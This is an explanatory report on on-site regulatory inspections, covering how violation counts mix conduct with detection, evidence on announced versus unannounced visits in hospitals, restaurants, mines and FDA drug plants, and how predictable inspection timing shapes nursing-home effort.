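# On-Site Inspection Powers: What the Evidence Shows and What It Means for AI Oversight

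## What inspections do and why their results are hard to read

An inspection is an official examination of an organisation's conduct by people with legal authority to carry it out, normally at the place where the work is done. Governments use inspections to enforce rules on food hygiene, mine safety, public housing, medicines, pollution and the care of the elderly, and some have begun to give similar powers to the bodies that oversee companies that develop or use AI. Inspectors arrive with or without warning, walk through the premises, read records, question staff, take measurements and write down the breaches they find. The OECD's *Regulatory Enforcement and Inspections* (2014), a guide for governments, defines inspections more widely, to include checks of products and documents by authorised officials.

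Audits and product tests resemble inspections, and people often use the words loosely. An audit is an examination by an outside firm or body, often hired by the organisation itself, and the auditor usually has no legal powers. A restaurant chain can choose its auditor, negotiate what the auditor will look at and let the contract lapse, but it can do none of this with the county health department. Under the 2011 international guideline on auditing, quoted in IADC's drilling-industry glossary (*Audit Plan*), auditors may compare their evidence with policies and procedures as well as legal requirements, so an audit may only check whether a firm follows its own rules.

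A product test, such as culturing a sample of ice cream for bacteria, reveals little about how the factory cleans its pipes on days when nobody takes a sample. The international standards body's vocabulary for this field, ISO (2020), lists testing, inspection and certification as separate activities. The body's definition of inspection, which the US standards institute reproduces in its glossary (NIST's *inspection*), requires only that somebody examine an item and determine whether it meets requirements, so a private company can do it. Official inspectors also have legal authority, so a firm that turns one away usually breaks the law, whereas turning away a private auditor may breach a contract.

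Inspections can find violations so that somebody corrects them, deter new ones, and inform the regulator and the public. *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* (Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, 2026) describes how this works in American nursing homes. State inspectors must visit every home unannounced at least once every 15 months. A team of up to five, including at least one registered nurse, spends 4.9 days on site on average, interviewing residents and staff and watching the care. It can cite more than 200 kinds of violation and typically cites five or six. The home then files a plan of correction, and inspectors return up to three times to check whether it has followed the plan. The federal agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, publishes the findings so that families can compare homes. Deterrence works between visits, when no inspector is there but one might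 come. Inspectors are on site for only about five days a year, so residents receive nearly all of their care between visits.

Inspectors usually look for differences between written practice, meaning what an organisation's policies, records and reports state, and actual practice, meaning what its people do on an ordinary day. Suppose a restaurant fridge should stay below 5 °C, and the sheet taped to its door shows readings between 3 and 4 °C for every morning and evening of the month. An inspector puts a thermometer inside and it reads 9 °C, a problem that the sheet alone would not have revealed. The fridge may have failed an hour ago, or the cook may fill in the whole week's sheet on Monday.

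A fridge can also be cold even though nobody has filled in its temperature sheet since March. An inspector who checks only the paperwork will pass the warm fridge and fail the cold one. Inspectors in Maricopa County, Arizona, therefore check food temperatures with a thermometer and cleaning solutions with test strips (Makofske 2024, *Anticipated Monitoring, Inhibited Detection, and Diminished Deterrence*). When firms monitor themselves, the OECD advises inspectors to check whether the monitoring system works in practice instead of assuming it runs as designed.

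### What a count of violations contains

Most inspections end in a list of violations, and it is tempting to read the length of the list as a measure of conduct. The number is in fact a product:

violations found = violations committed × share detected

Violations committed are the breaches that exist at the site, and the share detected is the fraction of them that the inspector notices and writes down. *Inspection Technology, Detection and Compliance* (Jin and Lee, 2013), a study of restaurant hygiene in Florida, treats this share as a probability between 0 and 1 that rises with the inspector's effort. The share falls below 1 for ordinary reasons. For example, Florida's inspectors were supposed to check about 1,000 items on a single visit. The regulator learns only the number of violations recorded, not the number committed or the share detected.

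Suppose a site has 100 violations on an ordinary day and inspectors detect 60% of the violations present when they arrive. A surprise visit finds 100 × 0.6 = 60. If the inspectors instead give a week's notice and the site fixes half of its violations before they come, the visit finds 50 × 0.6 = 30. A few days later, the site returns to its old habits and has 100 violations again. A short-lived improvement that an organisation makes because it expects an inspection or is undergoing one is called window-dressing.

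Someone who compared the two reports would conclude that conduct had improved by half, though ordinary days had not changed at all. The same figure of 30 can also come about in other ways:

| Visit | Violations on an ordinary day | Violations present at the visit | Share detected | Violations found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise visit | 100 | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| Visit with notice, half fixed beforehand | 100 | 50 | 60% | 30 |
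| Surprise visit after a lasting improvement | 50 | 50 | 60% | 30 |
| Surprise visit by a hurried inspector | 100 | 100 | 30% | 30 |

Economists call the two kinds of change here detection effects and deterrence effects. A detection effect is a change in how many of the existing violations inspectors find. The hurried inspector is the simplest example. Advance notice is another, because it cuts the share of an ordinary day's 100 violations that reaches the report from 60% to 30%. A deterrence effect is a change in how many violations an organisation commits because it expects, or does not expect, to get caught. The site with the lasting improvement is an example if it cleaned up for fear of the next visit.

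### How the threat of a visit works

The standard account of deterrence comes from the economist Gary Becker. In Becker (1974), *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, he treated offending as a choice like any other: a person offends when the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Regulators use a simple version of the idea:

expected cost of a violation = chance of getting caught × penalty

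In an earlier paper on restaurant hygiene, Makofske separates the chance of getting caught into the chance that an inspection takes place and the chance that the inspector then detects the violation. Suppose a site has a 50% chance of being inspected in any year, inspectors detect 60% of violations, and each detected violation brings a penalty of 10,000 dollars. The expected cost of leaving a violation in place for the year is 0.5 × 0.6 × 10,000 = 3,000 dollars. If fixing it for the year costs 2,000 dollars, a site that cares only about money will comply.

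If advance notice lets the site fix half of its violations just before the visit, the chance that inspectors find any given one drops from 60% to 30%, and its expected cost falls to 1,500 dollars (leaving aside the price of the hasty repair). Year-round compliance then costs more than it saves, so the site may let violations increase on ordinary days. If they rise from 100 to 120 and the site still fixes half before each announced visit, inspectors find 60 × 0.6 = 36. That is 40% fewer than under surprise visits, although violations have risen by a fifth.

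Makofske stresses that deterrence depends on the organisation's own estimate of its chance of being inspected. If an inspectorate doubles its visits and nobody notices, it deters nobody new. A restaurant manager who wrongly believes that an inspection is due soon may keep the kitchen clean for months.

The formula also suggests that the state can enforce rules cheaply by inspecting rarely and fining heavily. Becker argued that when offenders are indifferent to risk, the state loses least by pushing the probability of conviction towards zero and raising the punishment to match, because detection costs money and a fine is only a transfer. But he also noted a common view among people with experience of the courts that a higher chance of conviction deters more than a harsher sentence, which in his framework is true only of offenders who like risk. In *Detection Avoidance*, Sanchirico objects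 that the theory treats the state's efforts to catch people as decisive and largely ignores offenders' efforts to avoid being caught. Heavy penalties make those efforts more worthwhile, so rare inspections with ruinous fines may lead to a good deal of concealment along with any compliance.

Penalties are seldom just fines. Jin and Lee put the expected fine for a Florida restaurant at 11 dollars per inspection, which on its own would give restaurants little reason to clean. A bad result can also bring a repeat visit that takes up the manager's time. In Maricopa County, inspectors can suspend a permit, and their reports appear in a public database and on the restaurant's Yelp page. Shimshack's *Environmental Enforcement and Compliance*, a review that draws on pollution, safety and tax enforcement, concludes that monitoring and sanctions are important deterrents but cannot explain all the behaviour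 researchers observe. Some organisations comply because they think they ought to, or because they fear for their reputation, and a change in inspection policy may have very little effect on them.

### Reading a rise or a fall

When inspectors find fewer violations, conduct may have improved or detection may have got worse. A rise is just as hard to interpret. Suppose better training raises the share of violations that inspectors detect from 60% to 80%, and the site responds by taking more care and cutting its violations from 100 to 75. Inspectors found 60 violations before the training and will find 60 after it (75 × 0.8), so a legislator who looks at the figures will conclude that the training achieved nothing. Something similar happened in Florida, where inspectors received handheld computers that reminded them of possible violations. The average number of recorded violations rose, which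 seemed to suggest little improvement in hygiene. Jin and Lee could show that restaurants had become more careful only after separating conduct from detection.

Police forces have faced this problem for longer than most inspectorates. Sparrow (2015), in *Measuring Performance in a Modern Police Organization*, notes that a successful campaign against offences that victims rarely report, such as bribery or violence within the family, often raises the recorded number at first. Sparrow also cites the social psychologist Donald Campbell's 1976 warning that the more officials rely on an indicator for decisions, the more open it becomes to corruption. Both sides may have reason to distort violation counts, since the inspected want a low number and inspectors may want a high or a low one, depending on what their superiors reward. The OECD tells governments to track the number of violations and the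 value of penalties as information about an agency's activity, but never to use them as indicators of its performance.

The choice of which sites to visit also distorts inspection results. Targeting sites with bad records is often a sensible use of inspectors' time, but it turns up more violations per visit than a random sample of sites would, and better targeting makes the whole industry look worse. The OECD suggests random, statistically representative surveys every few years as a check. Targeting also makes it unreliable to judge whether inspections work by comparing sites that get many visits with sites that get few, because the much-visited sites may well have been dirtier before the inspectors came.

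### How researchers separate conduct from detection

Random assignment deals with the problem of who gets inspected. Researchers randomly choose which sites receive more visits, or a different kind of visit, so that the groups differ at the start only by chance and a later gap between them can be attributed to the inspections. Studies of tax evasion have long relied on random checks for this reason. But random assignment does not show what a violation count means, because inspectors who visit more often also find more. Esther Duflo and colleagues doubled the frequency of environmental inspections at a randomly chosen group of Indian factories. As Makofske summarises the result, inspectors cited those plants more often, but average emissions did not change. Without emissions data, the researchers could not have told whether the extra citations reflected more pollution or closer scrutiny.

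A sudden rule change can partly substitute for random assignment, because detection changes immediately while conduct still reflects what the organisation expected under the old rule. Florida gave its restaurant inspectors handheld computers without warning the restaurants. At the first handheld visit, each kitchen was as clean as its owner had thought necessary for an inspection using a two-page paper form, so the jump in violations since the last paper visit measures detection alone. The later decline in violations measures how restaurants responded once they knew what to expect. Jin and Lee treat this decline as an upper limit on the response, because an inspector who expects a cleaner kitchen may look less hard.

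The argument fails if officials introduce the change where conditions are already getting worse, so Jin and Lee checked how the devices spread. In each district, several inspectors began using them on the same day, and a restaurant's previous violations had almost no bearing on whether its inspector carried one.

The Arizona case is the reverse. In May 2020, Maricopa County replaced surprise visits to hospital and nursing home kitchens with scheduled video calls, and it later went back to surprise visits. On the first surprise visit after the return, inspectors could see as much as before, but kitchen staff were probably still behaving as if the next inspection would be a scheduled call. Makofske could therefore infer how staff had been behaving from the number of violations recorded. The comparison group consisted of similar establishments that had received on-site visits throughout, and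 the two groups had followed nearly the same trend before the switch. Researchers can't choose when or where officials make such changes, however, and the pandemic changed much besides inspections.

The remaining approach is to measure conduct without relying on inspectors, but Gandhi and colleagues note that researchers can usually observe compliance only during inspections. Nursing homes are an exception because they must report each day's staff hours from payroll records, which the government can audit, and Medicare data record residents' deaths even when they occur elsewhere. Both sources cover the months when no inspector visits. The economist Eric Zou similarly used satellite readings to measure air pollution on days when official monitors were switched off.

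Independent measures are also uncertain, because the outcomes that matter most have many causes. A later OECD toolkit for assessing inspectorates gives the example of food poisoning, which depends on producers, distributors and consumers as well as inspectors. Deaths in nursing homes depend on how ill the residents were when they arrived, so Gandhi and colleagues had to check that the mix of patients did not change as the next inspection approached. Payroll data show exactly how many nurses were in the building, but not how well they looked after residents. Most inspected organisations have no comparable records at all. The only daily record of the restaurant fridge's temperature, for example, is the sheet on its door.

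## Announced and unannounced visits

In an announced inspection, the organisation knows the date, often long in advance. Hospital accreditation normally works this way. Outside surveyors check a hospital against a set of standards and grant or refuse a certificate. They set the date of the visit six to twelve months ahead so that the hospital can prepare and improve. In an unannounced inspection, an inspector who distrusts the temperature sheet on a fridge door can arrive without warning and open the fridge. The organisation isn't told the date, though it may still guess it if visits follow a regular cycle.

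Supporters of unannounced visits expect them to improve both detection and deterrence, because an organisation that does not know the inspection date cannot prepare specially for the day and has to stay ready all year. Hospital staff also complain that preparing for announced visits takes weeks of work.

The objections to unannounced visits are mostly practical. The one person who understands the maintenance records may be on holiday, and an inspector who has flown to another continent can't easily come back next week. A well-run organisation may also behave the same with or without notice, in which case surprise gains nothing. Researchers have found conflicting results on how much organisations change their behaviour when they know the date.

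### Hospitals and nursing homes

The largest experiment took place in Denmark, where the national accreditation institute surveyed public hospitals every third year, always with notice. Doctors complained about the paperwork and the time it took from patients, and the institute's board wanted to know whether to switch to surprise visits. Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues (2017), in *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys*, invited all 30 public hospitals to a trial and randomly assigned the 23 that took part, 12 to unannounced surveys and 11 to announced ones. Between August 2014 and March 2015, teams of one doctor and one nurse spent two days in each hospital and rated every department they visited on 113 indicators covering organisation, patient safety and the patient's path through the hospital.

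To keep the unannounced visits a surprise, the researchers slightly misled the hospitals. Each hospital received a date for a closing meeting with its management and assumed that the surveyors would come two days earlier. The surveyors did so at the 11 announced hospitals, but they came to the other 12 about three months before the meeting.

The surveyors produced 16,202 usable ratings, about 700 per hospital. They judged 96.0% of the ratings compliant in hospitals visited without notice and 96.5% in hospitals that had notice. In a statistical model that allowed for differences between indicators, the gap was −0.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.5 to +1.3), which could easily arise by chance (P = 0.54). Compliance with six safety-critical standards, which surveyors expect hospitals to meet in full, did not differ significantly either. Ehlers and colleagues concluded that unannounced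 visits were no better than announced ones at detecting quality problems in Danish hospitals.

The trial is nevertheless a weak test of surprise, mainly because the results had so few consequences for the hospitals. The organisers had agreed not to publish the results or let them affect any hospital's accreditation, so managers with notice had no formal reason to prepare. Ehlers and colleagues discuss whether some deliberately did nothing, since many people already regarded accreditation as a burden. They heard rumours of this but could not confirm them. If the warned hospitals did not prepare, the trial compared two groups of unprepared hospitals, and no difference would be expected. Even outside the trial, a poor survey in Denmark carried no formal financial penalty, although the institute published each hospital's accreditation status online.

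The surprise was also incomplete. The 12 hospitals knew that surveyors were due within months, and some may already have begun to tidy up.

The high scores make the result harder to interpret. The researchers planned the trial expecting 5% of ratings to fall short in the warned hospitals and 10% in the surprised ones, and the interval rules out a gap that large. But surveyors found so few faults anywhere that a much smaller gap could still matter. Only 3.5% of ratings fell short in the warned hospitals, against 4.0% in the surprised ones, which is about 13% more. Relative to the warned hospitals' rate, the interval runs from nearly 40% fewer faults under surprise to about 70% more. An increase of a fifth would have been a gap of 0.7 points, which the trial could not have distinguished from zero.

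Ratings from the same hospital also resembled one another far more than the researchers had assumed. On a scale from 0 (no resemblance) to 1 (identical), they had planned for 0.01 and found 0.11. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent ratings that would carry the same information:

16,202 ÷ (1 + 703 × 0.11) ≈ 207

The 16,202 ratings came from only 23 hospitals. With the planned intracluster correlation of 0.01, the effective sample size would have been about 2,000.

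Ehlers and colleagues knew of only one earlier empirical study, a pilot in two Australian accreditation programmes. In that pilot, by contrast, more organisations would have missed the accreditation threshold on short notice than had missed it at their previous survey.

Klerks and colleagues (2013) made an exploratory comparison of announced and unannounced inspections in Dutch nursing homes. Unannounced visits uncovered no more risks than announced ones, but they gave inspectors a better view of the care itself. Announced visits were suited to assessing how the home was organised. An inspector who arrives unannounced at breakfast can see whether anyone helps a frail resident to eat, which no manager can describe as reliably. To judge how the home plans its rotas or handles complaints, the inspector needs the manager and the files, and an appointment makes both easier to find.

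### An hour's warning in Las Vegas

Restaurants in Las Vegas have much more at stake than the Danish hospitals did. The local health district inspects each one at least once a year without notice. It gives 5 demerits for a critical violation, one that bears directly on food poisoning or injury, and 3 for a major violation. A restaurant with up to 10 demerits normally gets an A, so a third critical violation usually lowers the grade to a B. The restaurant then has a B on the grade card at its entrance, and the district inspects it again within 15 working days. The district closes a restaurant that gets more than 40 demerits.

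Casinos, hotels and shopping malls often house several restaurants, and an inspector commonly checks a number of them in one visit. Only the first is truly taken by surprise. The others can hear that a health inspector is in the building, and they have an average of 84 minutes before their own inspection. *Spoiled Food and Spoiled Surprises* (Makofske, 2020) used this pattern to measure the effect of a short warning. The data covered 8,375 routine inspections of 1,312 restaurants between January 2014 and March 2020. Each restaurant had been inspected first during at least one visit and later in the order during another.

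In the raw figures, restaurants received 46% more demerits when they came first. Part of that gap could arise because dirtier restaurants tend to come first, so Makofske compared each restaurant with its own results on other days, and also allowed for the inspector, the hour and the date. The gap shrank but remained large:

| What inspectors recorded | Increase when the restaurant came first |
|---|---|
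| All demerits | 21% |
| Critical violations | 31% |
| Major violations | 15% |
| Lapses a manager can fix with a reminder, such as unwashed hands | 26% |
| The same lapses plus quick jobs, such as wiping down surfaces | 18% |
| Faults nobody can fix the same day, such as bad plumbing or pests | 5%, close to zero |

The last rows are the best evidence that warning explains the gap. If inspectors were looking harder at the first restaurant, they would also find more pests and broken plumbing there.

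Makofske also tested other explanations. Inspectors might start with the restaurant they suspect most, but the result held after controlling for each restaurant's previous score, and it held for inspectors who had not done the previous inspection. Inspectors might also tire and record less later in the day, but the gap was about as large when the later restaurants were limited to those inspected within an hour of the start of the shift.

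The figures mean that inspectors record about one-sixth fewer demerits, and nearly a quarter fewer critical violations, when a kitchen has an hour or so to prepare. If the regulator then sends more inspectors to restaurants with bad records, it may target those least able to anticipate an inspection instead of the dirtiest.

An earlier study by Makofske found a weaker version of the same pattern in Los Angeles County. Restaurants were cited for significantly fewer violations on days when inspectors visited several establishments in their building than on days when they visited only one. The records listed dates but not times, so Makofske could not tell which restaurant was inspected first. The days with several inspections therefore included some restaurants that had no warning, so the estimate probably understated the effect.

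The results from Las Vegas and Denmark are closer than they look. On unannounced visits, surveyors found about 13% more faults in Danish hospitals, and inspectors recorded 21% more demerits in Las Vegas restaurants. The Danish trial was too small to show whether its difference was real. The restaurants had a strong reason to use every minute of notice they got.

### From the gate to the coal face

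Nobody gave a date to the Las Vegas restaurants that were inspected later. They learned of the visit because the inspector had already arrived elsewhere. Word of an inspector's arrival can spread the same way within a single large site, and some organisations have arranged for this to happen.

Upper Big Branch was a coal mine in West Virginia where an explosion killed 29 miners in April 2010. American law requires federal mine inspectors to arrive unannounced and makes it a crime to warn a mine that they are coming. Federal investigators found that guards at the mine's gate routinely announced the inspectors' arrival over the radio, and staff on the surface passed the message underground. While inspectors travelled from the entrance to the places where miners were cutting coal, foremen could improve the ventilation or deal with loose coal dust. In 2011 a jury convicted the mine's head of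 security of lying to investigators about the practice and of trying to have security records destroyed. Investigators also found that the company had noted hazards in its internal production records and left them out of the official book that inspectors read.

At Upper Big Branch, inspectors lost the element of surprise once they reached the gate. After the disaster, the federal mine safety agency began targeted inspections in which inspectors sometimes took control of a mine's telephones on arrival to prevent anyone from calling ahead. Arriving during a night shift or at several entrances at once serves the same purpose. In Las Vegas, the health district occasionally sent several inspectors to a large building together to inspect different restaurants. Makofske recommends this practice because each extra inspector adds a true surprise inspection without another trip.

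Officials inside the inspectorate can also warn companies of a visit. RAPS's *Asia Regulatory Roundup*, a bulletin from a professional society for people who work in medical regulation, reported that China's drug regulator expected some officials to tip companies off about its planned surprise inspections. The regulator introduced disciplinary measures for deliberate leaks, with referral to the police where it suspected a crime.

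Even when a visit is unannounced, staff know they are being inspected once the inspectors arrive. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) examines whether patient death rates differ during such visits. The Joint Commission, the main American hospital accreditor, has surveyed hospitals without notice since 2006. The study compares older Medicare patients admitted to nearly 2,000 hospitals during survey weeks between 2008 and 2012 with those admitted in the three weeks before or after. Of the patients admitted in survey weeks, 7.03% died within 30 days, against 7.21% in the other weeks. After adjustment for differences between patients, the death rate was 0.12 percentage points lower in survey weeks, or roughly one fewer death per 830 admissions. The gap was wider in large teaching hospitals, where the rate was 5.93% in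 survey weeks and 6.41% in the other weeks.

Patients could not time their illnesses around an unannounced survey, so the two groups should have been alike. Barnett and colleagues also found no difference in the number of admissions. The outcome they measured, like the nursing-home death records, does not depend on what inspectors write down. The study does not show what staff did differently, because other measures of patient safety, such as the rate of certain complications, did not change significantly. More careful attention at the bedside is a plausible but unproven explanation.

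The study also shows a limit of unannounced visits. Staff in these hospitals did not know the date in advance, but their patients still did slightly better while the surveyors were there. An unannounced visit can prevent staff from preparing beforehand, but they may still behave differently once inspectors arrive. Even a good unannounced visit will therefore record a somewhat better day than usual.

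### American drug inspections abroad

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects factories that make medicines for the American market, and more than half of those factories are abroad. For years, its inspectors almost always arrived at American plants without warning but generally gave foreign plants up to 12 weeks' notice, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress (*FDA Should Take Additional Steps to Improve Its Foreign Inspection Program*, 2022). Several investigators told the GAO that this notice made it harder to see a plant's true daily operations. Inspectors also often relied on translators supplied by the plant.

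Sweeney (2025), in *The FDA Drug Inspectorate Updates*, lists the FDA's reasons for giving advance notice as visas, access to the site, translators, inspectors' safety and the high cost of each trip.

From January 2014 to August 2015, the FDA cut notice for drug inspections in India to one business day or less. This was its first chance to see what would happen without the long warning. The journalist Katherine Eban described the results in a book on the generic drug industry, and *You'll never look at pill bottle same* (Chemjobber, 2019), a blog post, reproduces part of her account. Two inspectors had planned a surprise visit to one plant for a Monday but feared that the plant had heard about it. They came on the Sunday instead and found dozens of workers backdating documents in the quality control laboratory, along with a notebook listing the documents still to be fabricated. At another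 plant, the paperwork for sterility tests was perfect, but most of the samples did not exist.

Eban also reported that the share of inspections ending in the FDA's most serious classification rose by almost 60% during the initiative. This is suggestive but weak evidence, and the FDA published no evaluation of the initiative. The agency did not choose at random which plants got short notice, so the rise may partly reflect which plants it visited. A new head of the India office had pushed for the initiative, and investigators who expected fraud may have searched harder for it.

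The FDA let the initiative lapse in August 2015. It told the GAO that it had no adequate protocol or criteria for evaluating a programme limited to one country, and that it needed to analyse the data it had collected. It kept some of the methods, such as no longer involving the plants in inspectors' visa and hotel arrangements, which had been another way for them to learn the date. Several years later the agency still did not systematically record which foreign visits it had announced. It added a database field for this in June 2020.

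When Congress funded a new pilot of unannounced visits, the GAO urged the FDA to design it properly this time, with measurable objectives, a method for collecting data, a plan for analysing them, an assessment of whether the approach could expand to other inspections, and regular contact with those affected. The FDA adopted all five, according to GAO's *FDA Should Implement Strategies to Retain Its Inspection Workforce* (2024). The pilot began in India and China in March 2022 and compares visits made with no more than 72 hours' notice to visits announced at least eight weeks ahead. The FDA plans about 250 of each. By May 2024 it had started 142 visits in total, 110 of them unannounced.

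Progress has since been slow. Sweeney, a senior official in the drug inspectorate, put the pilot at about 61% complete in October 2025, and Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA official*, reported about 62% the following March. The FDA does not expect its final evaluation until it has finished all phases in both countries.

The agency changed its policy without waiting for that evaluation. In May 2025 it announced that it would expand unannounced inspections to foreign plants that make food, medicines and other medical products. In the press release, the FDA (2025) complained that foreign firms had often had weeks to prepare, and added that inspectors still found serious deficiencies abroad more than twice as often as at home. The figure shows that many serious faults remained after weeks of warning, presumably because the plants could not fix them in time or did not recognise them as faults. It does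 not show how much the plants concealed because they had notice. Inspectors choose many sites by risk, so the foreign plants they visit may be worse than average.

The FDA has since shifted toward unannounced visits. According to the FDA (2026), they made up 87% of its India office's inspections in the 2026 fiscal year up to August, compared with 47% the year before. In the China office, the share rose from 19% to 61%. These figures don't cover what inspectors found. The expansion may make it harder for the pilot to compare the results of announced and unannounced visits, because the FDA is making fewer announced ones.

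An agency that makes more of its visits unannounced may still carry out fewer inspections overall. *Foreign Food Safety Inspections Hit Historic Low After Trump Cuts* (Waldman and Roberts, 2025) found that foreign food inspections had fallen that year to their lowest level since 2011, excluding the pandemic. About two dozen current and former FDA officials blamed staff cuts. Foreign food plants may now get less warning before a visit, but they may also be visited less often.

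### What surprise costs

The FDA's pilot illustrates the staffing that unannounced foreign inspections require. Most foreign inspections used to involve a single investigator, but the agency decided that unannounced ones need two, for safety. Investigators based in the United States may need months to get visas and arrange travel, so short-notice work suits staff who live in the country. Those posts are hard to fill. In June 2024, four of the seven investigator positions in India and seven of the nine in China were vacant.

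Inspectors sometimes cannot inspect the plant they travel to. In the first phase of the Indian pilot, investigators arrived at one plant and found it had gone out of business. Another plant, whose products the FDA was already stopping at the border, told them it was not ready for an inspection. In both cases the agency sent the team to a different plant the next day. On two other visits, inspectors from another country's regulator were already on site, which caused no trouble. The FDA concluded that none of this required redesigning the pilot.

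Absent staff seem to be a smaller problem than one might expect. The FDA announces certain kinds of inspection inside the United States so that the right records and people are available, but only in specific programmes. Surveyors in Denmark who arrived three months early reported no shortage of time, data or staff, and the hospitals responded well.

The larger cost is the visits that a regulator can no longer afford to make. Suppose an inspectorate oversees 1,000 plants and can make either 200 announced visits a year with one inspector each, or 100 surprise visits with two. Suppose also, as in the earlier example, that inspectors detect 60% of the violations present and that notice lets a plant hide half of them. The chance that a given violation gets caught in a year is then:

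announced: 200/1,000 × 30% = 6%

unannounced: 100/1,000 × 60% = 6%

On these numbers the two policies deter equally well. Surprise visits deter more if notice lets plants hide more than half of their violations, and announced visits do if it lets them hide less. This calculation leaves out some advantages of surprise. A pair of inspectors will probably notice more than one would, and reports from surprise visits give the regulator a more accurate picture of an ordinary day. Still, an inspectorate should estimate how much its sites can hide before it pays double for surprise visits. Where surprise costs nothing extra, as when a Las Vegas inspector varies the order of restaurants, even a small gain in detection is worth having.

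### When notice matters

How much a site can hide depends partly on how much its managers care about the result. A manager who faces a public grade, a lost licence or a block on exports has good reason to spend the weeks before a visit getting ready. The Danish managers had no such reason. An inspectorate that tries out surprise visits should keep the normal penalties in place, because a trial without them may find no difference even where advance notice normally does a lot of harm.

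The value of surprise also depends on how long a fault takes to hide or fix. A cook can start washing their hands as soon as an inspector arrives, but replacing a refrigeration system takes longer than most regulators' notice periods. When a fault takes that long to fix, announcing the visit does little harm and may do some good, since a plant that replaces its refrigeration system in time for the inspection will usually still have the new one afterwards.

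People can usually change their behaviour more easily than a building's layout, so surprise is most useful when inspectors want to watch people work. Its value for checking records depends on whether the organisation is honest. An honest organisation will have much the same records with or without notice, and an appointment helps the inspector find them and someone who can explain them. But a dishonest organisation can use the notice to write new records, as the workers in the Indian laboratory were doing that Sunday.

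An inspectorate can sometimes get the benefits of both announced and unannounced visits by splitting a visit in two. Inspectors arrive without warning, go straight to the factory floor, ward or laboratory, and copy or seal the records there. They then arrange to meet the managers later in the week. This gives the managers time to prepare their explanations, but only after the inspectors have seen the work and secured the records.

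## How often inspectors come and whether the date can be guessed

An organisation can expect an inspection even when nobody has announced it. American nursing homes get no notice of their main inspection, but federal law requires one at least every 15 months and about once a year on average. A home inspected last March can be fairly sure that inspectors won't return for a routine visit in April, and that they may well come the following February. This warning is vaguer than the hour or so that some Las Vegas restaurants had because an inspector was already in the building, but it lasts for months.

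Researchers measure this with the inspection hazard, a term from the statistics of survival. It is the chance that a visit comes this week, given that none has come since the last one:

inspection hazard = sites visited this week ÷ sites still waiting when the week began

Suppose 100 homes all had their last inspection in the same week. In week 20 after that, all 100 are still waiting for their next inspection and inspectors visit none, so the hazard is 0%. In week 50, 60 homes are still waiting and inspectors visit 6 of them, so the hazard is 6 ÷ 60 = 10%.

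If the chance of an inspection is the same every week, a home learns nothing from counting the weeks since its last one. If the chance is zero for 52 weeks and 100% in the 53rd, the home knows which week inspectors will come. Most inspectorates fall between the two. Gandhi and colleagues plotted this chance for New York restaurants, mines, subsidised housing and FDA-inspected factories, and in every case the time since the last inspection was a good predictor of whether another was close.

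### Nursing homes between inspections

In American nursing homes, 74% of inspections come between 40 and 60 weeks after the previous one. If a home has not yet been reinspected, its chance of an inspection in a given week stays near zero at first, then climbs steeply from about week 35.

To see how homes respond, Gandhi and colleagues combined nine measures into a weekly index of effort. Most of the measures, such as total nursing hours per resident and hours worked at weekends, came from payroll records for 2017 to 2019. One of the two measures of care itself was the share of residents not taking antipsychotic drugs, which homes sometimes use to sedate people. The researchers compared each home's index with its level in weeks 21 to 30 after an inspection, when another is unlikely.

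Effort jumped during the inspection because homes brought in extra staff for about four days. It then declined for about 20 weeks but stayed above normal while inspectors might still return to check on corrections. After that it was flat until it rose again as the next inspection approached.

Patients were also more likely to die within four weeks in the middle of the inspection cycle, when effort was low, than near either end. Across the cycle, a one-standard-deviation increase in effort went with 5.4% fewer deaths. Effort varied by well under one standard deviation, so the change in any single home's death rate was small. Nearly all of the change occurred among patients in their first 90 days, many of whom were recovering from a hospital stay.

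Gandhi and colleagues predicted patients' survival from their condition before admission, and the prediction barely changed from week to week, so sicker patients in mid-cycle probably don't explain the pattern. The pattern also held when they counted deaths over a year instead of four weeks, so the extra care did more than delay deaths by a few days.

Tip-offs could also explain the rise in effort, but staffing did not increase in the three weeks before inspectors arrived. It jumped on the first day of the visit. Inspectors also found about 0.1 more violations when they came ten weeks sooner. This difference is small, but it would be hard to explain if homes had known the date.

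### Why an even risk produces more effort

Gandhi and colleagues found that homes' effort rose quickly as the risk of a visit went from zero to modest, and more slowly after that. Suppose a home makes 0 units of effort in a week with no risk of a visit, 7 units when the risk is 2% and 10 units when it is 4%. If one week has no risk and the next has a 4% risk, the home makes 10 units of effort over the fortnight. If both weeks have a 2% risk, it makes 14 units, although the inspectorate makes the same number of visits on average.

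Costs probably explain the curve. A manager can cover one extra shift cheaply, but covering more requires overtime or agency nurses, and hiring in a hurry is expensive.

Gandhi and colleagues then built a model in which each home decides every week how much effort to make, weighing the burden of that effort against the chance of an inspection and the result it would bring. They estimated that the current week carries 75% of effort's weight in the result, the week before it 18.75% and the one before that 4.7%, so the last three weeks account for about 98%. A home that can guess when inspectors will come therefore has a strong reason to put off its effort until shortly before they arrive.

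They used the model to compare schedules. Lives saved are counted relative to having no inspections. Information is how much the regulator knows about a home's current quality in an average week, where 100% is complete knowledge.

| Schedule | Lives saved per year | Information |
|---|---|---|
| Current frequency and timing | 886 | 56.3% |
| Current frequency, same hazard every week | 978 | 54.8% |
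| Current frequency, fixed date | 771 | 56.3% |
| 25% more inspections, current timing | 1,112 | 58.9% |
| 25% more inspections, same hazard every week | 1,225 | 56.8% |

Making the timing unpredictable saves 92 more lives a year, about as many as a 10% increase in inspections would. It costs almost nothing, whereas many states already struggle to carry out the inspections they owe. A 25% increase saves 226 more lives at today's timing and 247 more if the timing is unpredictable. (The paper's introduction puts extra inspections at 50% more effective when timing is unpredictable, but these figures imply about 9%.)

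Random timing leaves the regulator slightly less informed, because some homes wait much longer than a year for an inspection. Right after a visit, the regulator knows about 94% of what there is to know about a home's quality. Without another visit, this falls towards 47%, the part that reflects lasting differences between homes. On average, random timing lowers the regulator's knowledge by 1.5 percentage points. Gandhi and colleagues calculate that a regulator would have to value each percentage point at about 62 lives a year to prefer the current schedule.

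These gains come from a simulation that assumes homes would behave as before in the weeks when inspectors may return to check corrections. The model also leaves out any benefit from correcting the faults inspectors find, so it probably understates what inspections achieve overall.

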